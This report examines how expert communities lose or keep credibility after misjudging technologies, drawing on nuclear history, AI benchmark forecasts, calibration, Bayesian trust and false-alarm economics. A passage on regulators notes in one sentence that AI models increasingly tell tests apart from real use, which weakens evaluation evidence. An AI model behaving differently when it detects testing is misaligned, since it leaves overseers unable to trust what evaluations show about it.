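# How expert communities lose or keep credibility when they misjudge a technology's capabilities

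## What credibility is and how a capability can be misjudged

Expert communities sometimes tell governments and the public that a technology can do more, or less, than it turns out to do. Nuclear energy has a famous example of each error. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of using atomic energy with the means of the day "moonshine". In December 1942 Enrico Fermi demonstrated a controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago, as Wattenberg recounts in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993). In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", but households still pay for metered electricity.

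In this report, an expert community means the people trained to judge a technology, whom others ask for that judgement. Those others can seldom check the answer. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) describes how laypeople who cannot work out "what is true" have to ask "whom to believe" instead. Ministers and judges are also laypeople on most technical matters. So when experts misjudge a technology, outsiders have to decide how far to believe them next time, and governments have to decide how much say to give them.

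### Capability claims

A capability claim is a public statement about what a technology can do now, or will be able to do by some date, under stated or unstated conditions. The conditions often get lost. Rutherford's full sentence, quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), covered only "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge, and within those limits it was sound. Those means were a machine that fired protons at lithium. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million split one. With protons of one million electron volts, an experimenter put in roughly six million times the energy that came out. The New York Herald Tribune left Rutherford's limits out of its headline, "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". Rutherford himself said in a January 1936 lecture that slow neutrons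 opened up new possibilities, if only someone could find a way to produce them with little energy. Uranium fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered by accident in December 1938, turned out to provide one.

Strauss also attached a condition, but his was about who was speaking. He told the science writers that a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions, but that "as a person" he would venture a few. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), suggests in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* that Strauss may have trusted future generations to note the difference, but the distinction was lost. The president of one electric utility called the phrase "a myth", a trade journal called it a "delusion", and in 2003 the chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute was still complaining that it had plagued the industry since the early days. A whole field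 can lose credibility over a claim that most of its members never made and some publicly disowned.

Even a carefully worded claim can mislead if the speaker and audience have different questions in mind. Someone who asks what a system can do may want to know what it achieves in a test, what it tends to do, how widely people use it, or what changes as a result.

Tests can understate or overstate what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. A system can fail a test because the testers asked badly. Language models, for instance, suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The effort testers put into getting a system's best performance is called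 elicitation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also point out that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build software that works.

What a system tends to do, its propensity, is a separate matter, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. The usual model of testing puts the probability of success at

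P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failing to passing, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Success is now likely only when the tendency θ lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. Suppose a system may choose between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the sure $10, so both earn less on average than they could, even if their arithmetic is perfect. When the researchers pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other, a tendency estimated on one set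 of questions predicted behaviour on new ones, and tendency and capability together predicted it better than either alone. The team wrote easy multiple-choice questions so that limits in ability would not affect the results, and it is unclear how well the method would work on messier tasks.

Use and effect are even further removed from a technology's underlying ability. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), but the panel also found that access alone does not bring equal benefit, because people need data, skills and working institutions to get much out of the tools. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training before it is used.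 Strauss's claim was about effect, which can differ greatly from ability. The utility's president pointed out at the time that fuel made up only a small part of a customer's electric bill, so even free fuel would not have eliminated the bill.

### Four ways to be wrong

An expert can overrate or underrate a technology's abilities or its dangers. The physics of the atom provides an example of each of these four errors.

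| Error | What experts told their audience | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkept promise | A benefit or ability is coming | It did not arrive as announced | Strauss, 1954: electricity too cheap to meter |
| False alarm | A danger is coming | It did not occur | Soddy, 1903: a detonator might blow up the earth |
| Failed reassurance | The danger is slight | It then occurred | Millikan, after 1927: humans cannot do "titanic physical damage" |
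| Mistaken dismissal | The technology cannot do this | It then did | Rutherford, 1933: "moonshine" |

The two men in the middle rows, Frederick Soddy and Robert Millikan, were arguing with each other. Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford, described the earth as a storehouse of explosives, possibly awaiting only a suitable detonator. Millikan, the head of Caltech, blamed him for raising a "hobgoblin" and replied that only the heavy elements, which make up less than one percent of all matter, would release energy by breaking up. Badash and colleagues remark that one percent was plenty. Soddy was right about the energy but wrong that the planet might explode, so it is hard to say whether his record should count as a false alarm or a good warning. Because he said "possibly" and gave no date, his claim strictly speaking can't be refuted, but for the same reason it can gain him little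 credibility.

People often expect both benefits and harms from the same capability, so if it fails to arrive, those who promised the benefits and those who warned of the harms are both wrong. An adviser who tries hard to avoid overestimating capabilities will underestimate them more often, and vice versa. Bengio and colleagues describe AI policymakers as caught between underestimating abilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to advances that may never reach practical use. Acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

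### Credibility

Credibility is how far an audience takes a source's word as a reason to believe something. It depends on the audience as well as the source, so the same physicist may have a lot of credibility in a ministry and very little in a newsroom.

Accounts of credibility have long listed much the same components. Aristotle wanted a persuasive speaker to have practical intelligence, a virtuous character and goodwill. Hendriks and colleagues found a similar set statistically. They had 237 people read a fictional blog post in which a fictional scientist described research on a drug to sharpen the mind, then rate the scientist on pairs of opposites such as competent–incompetent or honest–dishonest. The ratings fell into three groups: competence, honesty and goodwill. Honesty and goodwill were more closely correlated (0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement) than competence and goodwill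 (0.37), so readers can evidently think someone competent without thinking them well-meaning.

People rate scientists higher on competence than on honesty or goodwill. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people in which 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, but only 57% thought most scientists honest and 56% thought most were concerned about people's well-being. On its face, a wrong capability claim is a failure of competence, where trust is highest. It should damage credibility more when the audience takes it for salesmanship, because it then also reduces trust in scientists' honesty and goodwill, which is lower to begin with. This is an inference, because the readers in the blog study were judging a stranger and the survey respondents were judging scientists in general,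 not a field that had just made a public mistake.

### Policy influence, and who does the judging

Policy influence is how far a community's advice shapes funding, law, regulation or official practice. It differs from credibility, since the same person can find scientists trustworthy but be unwilling to rely on their guidance. The survey described in *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* measured these two attitudes separately, because relying on someone means handing over authority.

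The gap between deference and belief can be wider in government. In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a short statement by prominent AI researchers warning that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warnings of AI's developers and proposed steps towards global governance. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that Guterres presented a view as that of experts when experts were deeply divided on it. They also argue that no government can regulate AI without the cooperation of the companies and scientific bodies that build it, so a government may defer to experts without believing them. A community can therefore keep its influence after people stop believing it, because nobody else understands the technology. A community that people do believe may still be ignored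 if its advice is expensive or comes at the wrong moment.

Which misjudgments an audience notices depends on what it can observe. Funders see proposals with milestones and later see whether the product exists, so they easily notice an unkept promise. They rarely notice a mistaken dismissal, because a project they turned down leaves no result to compare. Regulators can demand data and inspect, and they have to deal with the consequences when a reassurance proves wrong. But the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models. Models also increasingly distinguish a test from real use, which weakens the evidence that even a well-staffed regulator collects.

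Legislators mostly hear testimony, often from witnesses who contradict each other. Reporters have quotations and events, and can compare an old remark with a new fact. They also tend to drop the conditions that experts attach to their claims, as happened with Rutherford's. The public has the headlines, and Fisher and Severini cite studies in which people without technical training rely on metaphors and cues from elites. Ordinary people also have their own experience with chatbots, which helps them judge how well a model drafts emails but gives them almost no evidence about whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

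### Calibration

Claims that come with a probability are better judged by their calibration than as right or wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. If a well-calibrated community gives a 10% chance to each of twenty separate dangers, about two will happen, and a critic can truthfully list about eighteen that did not.

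A handful of cases is also too few to judge a forecaster's calibration. Ten independent events with a 10% chance each will all fail to happen about 35% of the time (0.9^10), so a forecaster who gave ten such warnings and saw none come true may still be perfectly calibrated. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that asked how likely it was that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and generalists with strong forecasting records gave 8%. One outcome will hardly settle which group was better calibrated. Most historical predictions are even harder to assess because, like "moonshine" and "too cheap to meter", they didn't include a probability.

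### What case histories can show

Most of what we know about experts who misjudged a technology comes from individual cases, and the cases people remember are not representative. People remember the dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" because it was a good line and proved badly wrong. Hardly anyone quotes two other physicists from the same newspaper story: Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley, who thought that getting energy from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship", and a physics chairman at New York University, who refused to believe that discovery had come to an end. Thousands of correct assessments have left no anecdote. We therefore can't use the famous failures to estimate how often experts err or how much an ordinary error damages their credibility.

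Whether an expert misjudged a technology can also be unclear. It is debatable whether Rutherford made an error, given the conditions he attached. Defenders of Strauss have argued for decades that he meant fusion power, then a secret programme, but Wellock searched Strauss's papers and found no evidence of this. A warning that people act on can prevent what it warned of and then look like a false alarm.

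The hardest problem in judging how a mistake affected a community's influence is that nobody can observe the influence it would have had otherwise. Physicists largely dismissed atomic power in the 1930s, and their field then went from having little money to lasting dependence on government funding. The war and the bomb contributed to that change, so it doesn't show that the mistaken dismissal did physicists no harm. It is just as hard to attribute the nuclear industry's later troubles to the phrase "too cheap to meter", because the industry also had accidents and high costs.

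Still, a single well-documented case can disprove a general rule. If one community kept its influence after a bad public error, such errors do not always end influence. Cases also preserve the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time. If a minister or funding agency wrote that they cut a programme because the experts' prediction failed, that is much better evidence of the error's effect than a budget that fell a few years later. Officials do sometimes cite an error to justify a decision they had already made.

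## How expert communities come to misjudge a capability

Remarks like "moonshine" show that experts get technologies wrong, but seldom by how much, because the remarks didn't include numbers. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are better documented. In recent years researchers have collected dated, numerical forecasts of what AI systems would do, and many of the dates have passed. Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of test questions, because benchmark results are easy to check.

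### Weak tests and old versions

A test result is only a lower bound on a system's ability. The same system may do more with better elicitation, as language models did when researchers had them add large numbers step by step. Nobody can prove that they have found the best prompt, so it is always safer to say "the system failed when we tried" than "the system can't".

Claims about what a model can't do tend to lose their qualifications in stages. A team tests one model and reports some months later that it failed. A journalist or an official then writes that "AI" can't do the task, though by then the developer may have replaced the model twice. Slogans can likewise remain in use after the models they described have been replaced, as has happened with "stochastic parrots", which critics coined in 2021 for the language models of that time.

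Even people who follow AI closely reason from old versions of it. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast how AI would score at the end of 2025. After the survey opened, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, from 2.0% to 24%, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated their reference numbers only several weeks after the survey's release. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found that some respondents had started from the lower figure.

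In the same survey, an up-to-date starting figure would have removed only a small part of the error in the revenue forecasts. Respondents saw a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which relied on an August figure for OpenAI. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

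Readers can also overestimate a capability by applying a result too broadly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trend in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Many people took it to cover all tasks, although the data came only from software tasks that a program can score. METR (2025) regretted not making that limit clearer in its blog post, the version most people were likely to read.

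### Drawing the wrong curve

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts of AI benchmark scores that he had commissioned from professional forecasters. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The best MATH score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%.

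That summer the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, began its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They, too, expected AI to move more slowly than it did. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened:

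| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general advance in language models lay behind all four of these outcomes, so they were not independent, and the table probably shows one large mistake four times. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been one in 30,000 by the superforecasters' numbers and one in 500 by the experts'.

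Part of that mistake is arithmetical. Suppose a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will predict 10% after two years, but it will reach 32%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits to this error in his own forecasts. He also admits to a second error. When progress sped up after 2024, he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of his fellow forecasters predicted. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

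A doubling curve can't continue forever, especially on a test with a maximum score of 100%. The AI Digest's respondents forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because scores tend to rise fast in the middle of their range, but the result was 80.9%. The historian Henry Adams made a much larger error of this kind. Fisher and Severini recount that he started from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

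Still, experts who add their own judgement to a trend line don't reliably improve on it. Individual participants in the tournament failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend line either.

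The widest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In *Wave 2* (2025), a round of its standing AI panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of the seven or substantially help to. Their median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it the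 next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the forecast on Metaculus was about 2035 just before the announcement, though some users had probably not updated their numbers for a while.

The panel's sceptics had reasonable grounds for doubt in 2025. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. But the rate at which human mathematicians had solved these problems turned out to be a poor guide to how AI would perform. Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities considered the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. One event of this kind is also much weaker evidence against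 a 10% forecast than against a median date of 2054.

Forecasts of machines that match humans in all abilities are harder to score because the outcome is still unknown. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects earlier polls. In one that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, 17% of the computer scientists expected computers with adult human intelligence in about twenty years, which was far too early. At a 2006 conference, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom's own respondents, polled in 2012 and 2013, gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2040. Müller and Bostrom remark that forecasts tend to be about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made.

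Later surveys used a stricter definition, under which machines must outperform humans at every task. The 2022 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed a year later gave 2047. The estimate moved by 13 years in one year, so at least one of the two dates was badly off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or returning to the customary number of years away.

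The 2026 panel rounds look much like the earlier ones. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) records that on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the predicted increase had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left. The same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. The institute defined AGI as AI that outdoes highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of the same human labour.

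### Mistaking ability for use

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later earned a Nobel Prize, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Demand for radiologists rose instead, and the New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them than in 2016. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tracker, lists the forecast as missed.

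Hinton claimed that software would read scans better than people, which has come true for some narrow kinds of scan, and that hospitals would therefore need fewer radiologists. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for diagnoses, and because cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton told the newspaper in 2025 that his remark had been too broad and that he had meant image analysis. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute about self-driving cars compared AI to a battery. Capabilities charge it quickly, but it discharges more slowly, as companies go from city to city and from regulation to regulation.

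METR measured how much AI's ability can differ from its usefulness. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR consulted had predicted savings of nearly 40%, so both groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. At the time, METR's own tests showed AI completing software tasks that take humans one to two hours.

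The follow-up, which began in August 2025, shows how hard it is to keep such a finding current. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who came back were 18% faster with AI (the interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower), and that 47 newcomers were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most had dropped out. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

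Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 80% of the time on three of them and 10% on the other seven, an average of 31%. If the developer withholds the first three, the trial measures a saving of 10%. METR says that only a minority of developers and tasks dropped out, which limits the bias, but it calls its new data very weak evidence about the size of the gain. Someone who uses the 2025 slowdown to judge the AI of late 2026 is therefore relying on results from older AI and a measurement that METR no longer trusts for current tools.

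### Money, programmes and caution

People who build a technology usually need other people's money before it works, and a confident date helps them get it, as it helped machine translation after Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a small system in 1954. The heads of AI companies have similar reasons for optimism, and some of their forecasts have been too early. AI Forecast Ledger lists three among its four misses: that AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Todd is more lenient, finding that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the Ledger marks a forecast as missed once its date has passed, whereas Todd measures how late the predicted result arrived. The Ledger also collects the most prominent predictions,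 which are unlikely to be the most careful ones.

An agency that has to vouch for the safety of its own programme is under the opposite pressure, because it may lose the programme if it admits a danger. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which Strauss chaired, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974.

A forecaster's motives or mood may explain a forecast that others dislike, but they don't show whether it is wrong. Fisher and Severini collect some explanations of this kind from the AI debate. The investor Marc Andreessen suspects that chief executives who warn of danger want regulation that shuts out competitors, while the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the optimists' views to a political ideology. Hinton attributed his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed".

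Guessing at other people's incentives can cause errors. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, because the scores would attract scrutiny. Respondents forecast a score of 62%, and the actual score was 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks suspicion of the company explains a little of this miss, but that respondents mainly underestimated how much a model could help a beginner.

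Scientists also have a reason to understate that has nothing to do with money. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They found that the UN climate panel's assessments had underpredicted several key effects of warming and overpredicted others less often, although critics often accused the field of alarmism. They attributed the underprediction to scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which lead careful authors to require more support for an alarming result than for a reassuring one before publishing it. Their evidence, a set of cases including Arctic ozone loss and the West Antarctic ice sheet, makes the pattern plausible but can't separate the effect of these norms from ordinary gaps in the models.

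METR faced this kind of choice when its study found that AI tools slowed developers down. Its researchers considered playing down that result and leading with the developers' overestimate of how much the tools had helped them, which was statistically firmer and less likely to mislead readers about AI in general. They kept the slowdown in the headline of their main chart, alongside the date of the tools and the developers' experience, because hiding it would have misled readers if their own high opinion of AI was wrong.

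### Which way the errors run

The tournament's forecasters mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but they overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the domain experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

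In both fields, the domain experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Two fields and a handful of questions are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that specialists tend to expect more of the technology they study, and that whether this makes them more accurate depends on the technology. The results likely differed because a new model can raise a benchmark score overnight, whereas a hydrogen plant takes time to finance and build.

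Forecasters were also right about a good deal. The AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 1.1 on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research skills, and the result was 1.13. Most forecasters on the institute's panel expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. The AI Digest group overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. Some forecasts of AI itself also ran ahead of events, including the scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%.

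None of this yet helps a government choose between the experts' long-range warnings. In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as well as those who expected them later. The panel is still making long-range forecasts, and in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030.

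## How much trust a wrong claim should cost

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the amount of trust a source should lose when a warning doesn't come true. Suppose an audience thinks a source equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. Both kinds of source give a certain danger a 10% chance. When the reliable one says so, the danger occurs 10% of the time, and when the alarmist says so, it occurs 1% of the time. If nothing happens, the audience has seen something that follows 90% of a reliable source's warnings and 99% of an alarmist's. The probability that the source is reliable is now

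(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

Trust has barely moved from 0.50. After ten such warnings with no event, it is about 0.28. If the eleventh warning proves correct, trust rises to about 0.79, because an event is ten times more likely after a reliable source's warning than after an unreliable source's. The calculation treats the warnings as independent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, they will tend to fail together, and the audience learns less than it would from ten independent failures.

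Now suppose the audience heard "it will happen", and such statements are right 90% of the time from a reliable source and 10% of the time from an alarmist. One non-event lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.10. It would take about 23 warnings of a 10% chance, each followed by a non-event, to lower trust as much. The flat claim doesn't raise trust more when it comes true, either, since trust rises to 0.90, compared with 0.91 when the source had put the danger at 10%.

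### What the audience heard

Audiences often infer a higher probability than the expert had in mind. In October 2005, when many people feared an H5N1 bird flu pandemic, the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how likely the virus was to start passing efficiently between humans within three years. Most said about 10%, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. Technology experts invited to the same meeting gave higher figures, probably because they saw how worried the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But the health experts also expected about 15% of those infected to die, so a 10% chance was enough to worry them.

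The press covered H5N1 heavily without giving the probability of a pandemic. Anyone who took officials to mean 70% would have thought them alarmist when no pandemic came. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that officials' 70% warnings come true 70% of the time, and the alternative is that they are alarmists whose 70% warnings come true 10% of the time. One non-event cuts that confidence to 25%. But officials who meant 10% should have lost almost no trust.

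Vague wording leaves the audience to guess. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a founder of the profession, asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Advice that simply says to act has a similar defect. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) describes a laboratory game in which false alarms did more harm to such advice than to stated probabilities.

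Stated probabilities also have a weakness, because a single outcome can't refute any of them except 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they can always reply that they had allowed a 30% chance of that.

### When a false alarm is worth it

The probability at which an expert should warn of a danger depends on how much the precaution costs relative to the loss it prevents. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that has probability p, going without it costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when p is higher than C/L, the cost-loss ratio. If the precaution costs one twentieth of the loss, the expert should warn at 5%, and about 19 in 20 warnings given at that level will be false alarms.

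*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the same calculation to Aesop's fable. Answering a call costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs $600, so the ratio is 0.1. The boy should therefore call when the chance of a wolf reaches 10%, and the villagers should tolerate up to nine false alarms in every ten calls, but in the fable they stop coming after two or three.

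An expert's false alarm ratio doesn't by itself show whether they warn too readily, because many warnings concern dangers well above the threshold for warning. If the probabilities of the dangers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an expert who warns of everything above 5% will have a false alarm ratio of about 48%, compared with 95% if every danger were right at the threshold.

The expert and the audience may also have different ratios. Suppose an expert's ratio is one twentieth, and a minister's is one quarter because the minister has to find the money and face the people whom the precaution inconveniences. Both accept that the danger has a 10% chance, so the expert is right to want action and the minister is right to refuse it. If the expert only says "act", the minister will see about nine in ten such warnings come to nothing and may conclude that the expert exaggerates, when they actually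 disagree about costs. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend giving the probability, so that each user can apply their own ratio.

Many audiences don't make this calculation, and they respond less as false alarms accumulate. Roulston and Smith model such an audience by assuming that the share of people who heed a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so a 5% threshold means that 5% of people respond. If the forecast probabilities are spread evenly and the precaution costs little compared with the loss it prevents, average costs are lowest with a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%. The UK Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. If the precaution costs one twentieth of the loss, raising the threshold from 5% to 58% cuts the average cost by about a third.

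The drawback is that forecasters give no warning of a danger with a 40% chance of happening. The benefit also shrinks to less than 5% when the danger is rare and the audience very impatient, because few forecasts reach the level at which people respond. The link between threshold and response is also an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship is poorly understood.

### Keeping score

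The Brier score measures a forecaster's record over many claims. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and only the last one happens. The gaps are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, and their squares are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, which average to a score of 0.09. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

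The score rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

as Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, sets out. No one can avoid the first term, which comes from chance. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it disappears when q equals p.

Comparing scores from different sets of events, though, would favour the alarmist of the opening example. The reliable source, whose 10% dangers occur 10% of the time, can expect a score of 0.09. The alarmist, whose 10% dangers occur 1% of the time, can expect 0.018, which looks five times better. The alarmist does better because it is easy to score well on events that almost never happen. Someone who gave those same events 1% would expect 0.0099. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare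 scores from different sets of events, so critics who want to compare two communities have to put the same questions to both.

When a community has only its own past warnings, an audience can count how many came true. For the two sources in the example, about twenty resolved warnings are usually enough:

| Dangers that occurred, out of 20 given a 10% chance | Chance of this record for a reliable source | Chance for an alarmist | Trust afterwards, starting from 0.50 |
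|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 82% | 0.13 |
| One | 27% | 17% | 0.62 |
| Two or more | 61% | 2% | 0.95 or higher |

Even then, a reliable source has about one chance in eight of a blank record that makes it look like an alarmist.

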